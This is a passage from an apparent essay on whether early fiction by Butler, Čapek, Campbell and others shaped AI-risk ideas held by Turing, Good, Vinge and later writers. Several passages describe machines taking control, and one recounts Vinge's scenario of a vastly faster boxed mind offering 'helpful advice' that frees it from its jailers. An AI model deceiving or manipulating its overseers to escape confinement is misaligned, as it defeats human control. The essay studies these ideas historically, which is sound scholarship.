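But people in those stories decline because they lose skill, curiosity or will. In Kulveit's argument they could stay as clever and determined as ever and still lose out, as skilled hand weavers did to factories. The machines in "Twilight" also go on serving people for millions of years after the people have stopped being useful. Kulveit and his co-authors fear that this service would fail as money, land and energy went to whatever was most productive. Campbell also leaves out competition, which might lead people to hand over decisions they badly wanted to keep. People in his stories give up their skills because life is easy.

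"With Folded Hands ..." is a little closer, because the humanoids bankrupt Underhill before they take over his house. They then overprotect him, which is the opposite of what Kulveit fears.

The best match is an older idea, that how machines treat people depends on whether they need them. Butler's machines would be kind because they needed people, while Eliot's needed nobody. Kulveit's argument applies the same reasoning to firms and governments. It also makes Kenlin's curious machine in "Twilight" seem irrelevant, because even a whole population as curious as Kenlin could lose its influence if firms and governments stopped needing it.

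## Whether the stories influenced later thinking about AI

Good's argument and the worry about gradual disempowerment both resemble the stories, but people can reach the same idea separately. In 1966, for example, D. F. Jones published *Colossus*, a novel in which America and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers and one of the machines takes over the planet. The same year, a writer named Cade seriously argued that rival nations would surrender their decisions to such machines. Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists both. Both writers were living through the arms race, so each could have reached the idea without the other.

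The case for influence is stronger if a later thinker probably read the story, and stronger still if he cites it. A citation proves that he knew the story, but not that it influenced him, because he may already have had the idea and cited the story to illustrate it.

| Earlier work or author | Later thinker | Evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, *Erewhon* | Alan Turing | He names it in 1951 | Citation |
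| Butler | Norbert Wiener | He names Butler in 1960 | Citation |
| Čapek, *R.U.R.* | Winston Churchill | He mentions it in 1931 | Citation |
| An unnamed story | I. J. Good | He describes it in 1965 | Citation of a story nobody has identified |
| Asimov, "Runaround" | Marvin Minsky, AI researcher | His own recollection | Reading |
| Campbell, as an editor | Vernor Vinge | A rejection letter | Personal contact |
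| Campbell, "The Last Evolution" and "The Machine" | Good | None beyond the likeness | Resemblance |

### Turing and *Erewhon*

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a radio talk of about 1951, Turing considers what would follow if thinking machines were possible. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". People should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'". Turing (1950) had already listed "The Book of the Machines" in the bibliography of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*.

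*Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) collects evidence that Turing had known the novel for most of his life. His mother remembered that he was particularly fond of it in his late teens, and thought it "possibly set him to think about the construction of an actual intelligent machine", a guess she published after his death. In 1948 Turing met Nicholas Furbank, who had written a biography of Butler and became one of Turing's closest friends.

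Other people linked Butler's Erewhon to real computers before Turing did so in print. In June 1949, Turing told The Times that a machine might eventually compete with the human intellect in any field. A Benedictine monk, Dom Illtyd Trethowan, wrote to the paper that even materialists might have to guard themselves against hostile machines, as the Erewhonians did. Educated readers evidently knew the book well enough to need no explanation.

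Turing takes the outcome from Butler but little of the argument. In *Erewhon* the danger is that people come to depend on machines and keep improving them, whereas Turing's machines take control by thinking better than people do. Gonçalves thinks Turing owes Butler more than the outcome. In a 1948 report, Turing compared intelligent machines to another animal species superseding mankind, which Gonçalves considers Butler's idea even though Turing doesn't name him. In 1950 Turing also compared the education of a "child machine" to evolution. The machine's initial structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment takes the place of natural selection. Butler's letter also describes machines evolving through human selection, but Turing could have got the idea from Darwin's work instead.

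Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant all this. The historian Jack Copeland dismissed the 1951 predictions as "comic-strip stuff". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot thinks Turing was gently mocking people who panicked about AI, though with a serious edge. Gonçalves reads the talks as satire aimed at intellectuals who feared for their own standing. Turing's friend Robin Gandy said that Turing wrote the 1950 paper less as philosophy than as propaganda, to make people take computers seriously. Citing a well-known comic novel would have suited that purpose. But Turing seems to have given a real estimate in another 1951 broadcast, where he called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years.

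Later writers have made this link harder to see. Muehlhauser's timeline starts with Butler and quotes Turing's sentence about machines taking control, but ends the quotation just before the words about *Erewhon*. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), which Muehlhauser wrote with Nick Bostrom, ends it at the same place, so neither text shows that Turing was citing a novel.

### Good's unnamed story

Good acknowledged science fiction in his 1965 paper. Just after saying that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, if it is docile enough, he called it "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction" and added that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. flyingpenguin reprints both remarks. "This point" could mean the last invention, the need for control or both, but in each case Good was saying that science fiction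 had already made it.

Good then mentions a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one. He doesn't name it, but it doesn't sound like Campbell's, in which F-1 builds its own replacement. So the one story that Good certainly knew gave him an objection to his argument. He replies in the same paper that the machine could gradually improve itself instead.

Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* cites a 1996 interview in which Good traced the paper to his work on artificial neural networks. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed in 1949 that learning strengthens the connections between nerve cells that are active together, and Frank Rosenblatt had built the Perceptron, a machine that learned to recognise simple patterns. Barrat says IBM asked Good to evaluate the Perceptron in 1960, but Good had already lectured on perceptrons at IBM in December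 1958. The published version of that lecture contains his first prediction of an explosion.

The word "explosion" probably comes more from the atomic bomb than from the pulps. In lectures in December 1949, von Neumann said that below a critical size, machines that build machines produce simpler ones, but above it the process can become "explosive". Turing compared the mind to an atomic pile in his 1950 paper, and Good wrote of a critical size in 1959. Good probably had not read von Neumann's lectures by then, since they were not published until 1966, but after Hiroshima anyone might have thought of the nuclear comparison.

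Good could also have found the idea of self-improvement in AI research. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) notes that it was one of the topics proposed for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* says that Good "first pointed out" in 1965 what might happen when machines boost their own intelligence, but Good had already done so in 1959, and Campbell's "The Machine" dates from 1935.

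Good is more likely to have learned of Butler's ideas through Turing. They worked together on codebreaking at Bletchley Park during the war, and Barrat says they discussed intelligent machines there. Turing could easily have mentioned *Erewhon*, a favourite novel of his. If he did, Good would have learned from it that machines might take over, but not that they might design better machines, which the novel doesn't say.

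A historian would need evidence such as a letter, a diary or a magazine with Good's notes in it to show that Campbell influenced Good. Without that, the best explanation for the similarity between "The Machine" and Good's 1965 paper is that the idea is simple. Anyone who grants that a machine can do any intellectual job will soon notice that designing machines is one of those jobs.

Thinking about AI also influenced fiction. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on the film *2001* (1968), which features the murderous computer HAL 9000. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Wilks (2019) says superintelligence has been a staple of science fiction and gives HAL as the most famous example.

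### Churchill and the word "robot"

Churchill mentioned *R.U.R.* in his 1931 essay "Fifty Years Hence". He used it to introduce the idea of growing human beings under glass and shaping them for particular kinds of work, such as tending a machine. The idea is faithful to Čapek's play, whose robots are biochemical, but it has little to do with machines that improve themselves or take over.

*Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* finds an echo of Butler in the same essay, where Churchill says mankind is "moving too fast to stop". This is only a resemblance. Butler wanted to destroy the machines, while Churchill hoped that mercy, pity, peace and love would grow as fast as science.

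*R.U.R.* had a clearer effect on vocabulary. In 1952 Wolfe Mays, a philosopher at Manchester, published a reply to Turing's paper. According to Gonçalves, Mays proposed calling devices that imitate human activity without any inner life "robots", to give them a separate name, and credited Čapek. Mays used the play to argue against thinking machines, so it influenced his argument without persuading him of its forecast.

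### Campbell's teacher and his readers

Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, taught Campbell, the author of "The Last Evolution", at MIT, according to a history of computing by Tony Hey and Gyuri Pápay that *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* cites. This does not show that they discussed self-improving machines. Campbell was a student there around 1930, and Wiener's *Cybernetics* appeared in 1948. Neither book reports what Wiener taught him, and a mathematics class need not have mentioned such machines.

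Good reports in the 1959 paper that Wiener told him a well-known model of nerve cells was based on Wiener's own unpublished work. The only recorded conversation between them was about credit for this model, so it doesn't show whether Campbell influenced Good through Wiener.

Campbell probably had more influence as an editor, because scientists read *Astounding*. In a 1949 letter, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and later an organiser of the Dartmouth conference, described himself as an avid reader of science fiction. Minsky, another organiser, was 14 when "Runaround" appeared in 1942, and recalled that he never stopped thinking about how minds might work after that. In 1966 he predicted that once programs could really improve themselves, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin".

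Minsky's recollection is good evidence that *Astounding* helped to interest him in minds, but "Runaround" is about a robot caught between rules, and nothing in it improves itself. Minsky was seven when the magazine published "The Machine". He may have read it later, but his remark about "Runaround" doesn't show that he did.

Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, is the best-documented link between Campbell and the modern debate. In March 1966, Campbell published Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee whose intelligence a computer amplifies, in *Analog*, the renamed *Astounding*. Vinge also tried writing something like a sequel, about the first human with an amplified mind. He later recalled that Campbell rejected it and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write this story.

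Vinge reasoned that if nobody can write convincingly about minds far beyond our own, nobody can predict what will happen once such minds exist. He called that point the singularity. Yudkowsky has said that the book in which Vinge told this anecdote drew him to the subject as a teenager. Campbell thus contributed a warning about the limits of fiction, although he had largely disregarded those limits in a 1932 story that ended with omniscient beings.

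In his 1993 essay on the singularity, Vinge quoted Good and argued that people could not safely lock up a superhuman machine. In a passage that Muehlhauser reprints, Vinge imagines a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers. Over several years of his own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. Five years for him would be less than three minutes for the jailers. F-2, by contrast, controls the first sphere by keeping a bigger gun, which works because the sphere attacks at once instead of offering advice.

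### How historians connect the links

Taylor and Dorin argue in *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* that today's debates about advanced AI continue a public conversation more than a hundred years old. Some participants responded to one another. Taylor and Dorin note elsewhere that Butler read Darwin soon after he reached New Zealand. Forster acknowledged a debt to Butler, whom Turing and Wiener both cited. Del Rey wrote a prequel to "Robots Return".

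But there are large gaps in the line of influence between these works. Marshall's unpublished talk, for example, could not have influenced the pulp writers. "Automata" sounds like Butler in places, but that doesn't prove that Wright had read him. The record suggests several separate traditions rather than one, the longest of which began with Butler.

Muehlhauser also describes ideas that changed gradually as they "passed from mind to mind". In the comments below the timeline, however, he defends this kind of history partly because it could help predict how often people reach such conclusions independently. A list arranged by date doesn't show whether an idea spread or several people had it separately. The timeline's entry on Butler's letter cites "The Last Evolution" as an early treatment of machines that threaten humanity, which is strange because the machines in that story die defending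 people.

One commenter complained that Muehlhauser had left out the sceptics and so "cherry picked" his examples. When Muehlhauser asked who had criticised these ideas before 1993, the commenter replied that people don't bother to criticise an idea until it becomes popular. The search for forerunners has a similar bias. The pulps printed hundreds of stories about future inventions, and a historian who knows what people worried about later can nearly always find a story that matches.

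"Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality" (2019), by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, surveys 300 works, some of them nonfiction, and identifies four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope for longer lives but fear losing their humanity, and hope for a life without work but fear becoming obsolete. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires but fear that people will stop needing one another, and hope to use machines to dominate others but fear an uprising. Because each fear comes with a hope, the same plots recur without anyone copying them. "The Machine Stops" and "Twilight" fit the scheme easily, but "The Last Evolution" doesn't, since its machines neither rebel nor make people miserable.

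Recent interest in these works mostly starts from present worries about AI, so it is not evidence that the works caused those worries. In 2026 Boing Boing recommended "The Last Evolution" and remarked that its closing line "reads differently" now. IFLScience's *In 1863 Samuel Butler Predicted AI Would Rise And Rule Over Humanity* reports that Butler's letter circulated again after Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, shared it. Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* quotes the passage in which the machines treat people kindly, despite the "doom" in its title.

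### Whether the fear comes from fiction

In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, published in Fortune a year before Good's paper, Burck (1964) also connected fear of computers with stories. He thought the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids of the science fiction magazines all played on the same "age-old fear" that human arrogance will overreach itself, and that the computer was giving this fear new substance. He therefore saw the fear as older than the stories, whereas critics sometimes say that people fear AI because they have absorbed too many stories about it.

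Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, says that our expectations about AI are "fundamentally shaped by fiction". Her evidence is that people attribute the idea of the singularity to the writers Stanisław Lem and Isaac Asimov as well as to Good. This shows that novelists had the idea early, but not that researchers learned it from them. She argues more convincingly that people overestimate the danger of a machine wiping out humanity and underestimate the danger of systems already in use, such as facial recognition and algorithms that inform court decisions. Fiction could contribute to that mistake by making some dangers more vivid than others, even if it didn't invent those dangers.

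The stories about machines that outlive humanity are a poor source for the most familiar fear about AI, that it will kill people. They give readers more reason to worry about becoming useless. Time's *The Mind in the Machine* says that writers from Čapek to Asimov present machines that will eventually take command but that a man can still beat every time. In Campbell's stories, however, the machines that outlive people are mostly kind to them, and no one beats the humanoids in "With Folded Hands ...".

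The usual reply to the charge is that an idea's origin doesn't determine whether it is true. The chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the ring because of the evidence for it, and an idea that a researcher got from *Astounding* should also be judged on the evidence.

This reply is right about arguments, but an opinion's origin does affect how much weight to give it. If a thousand people fear machines because they all saw the same film, their agreement is hardly better evidence than one person's fear. Writers also choose events that make a good story, and a machine that works properly for forty years seldom makes one. For this reason, Yudkowsky warned in a 2007 essay against treating fiction as evidence. The warning applies to comforting stories too, since the golden sphere is benevolent only because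 Campbell made it so.

Good's argument consists of a definition and some claims about design and speed, and it would be just as strong or weak if no one had ever written a story about robots. Barrat found that Good became much more pessimistic in old age. In a 1998 biographical note, Good said he now suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival" in the first sentence of his paper, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over. That claim about competition can also be judged without knowing what fiction he read.
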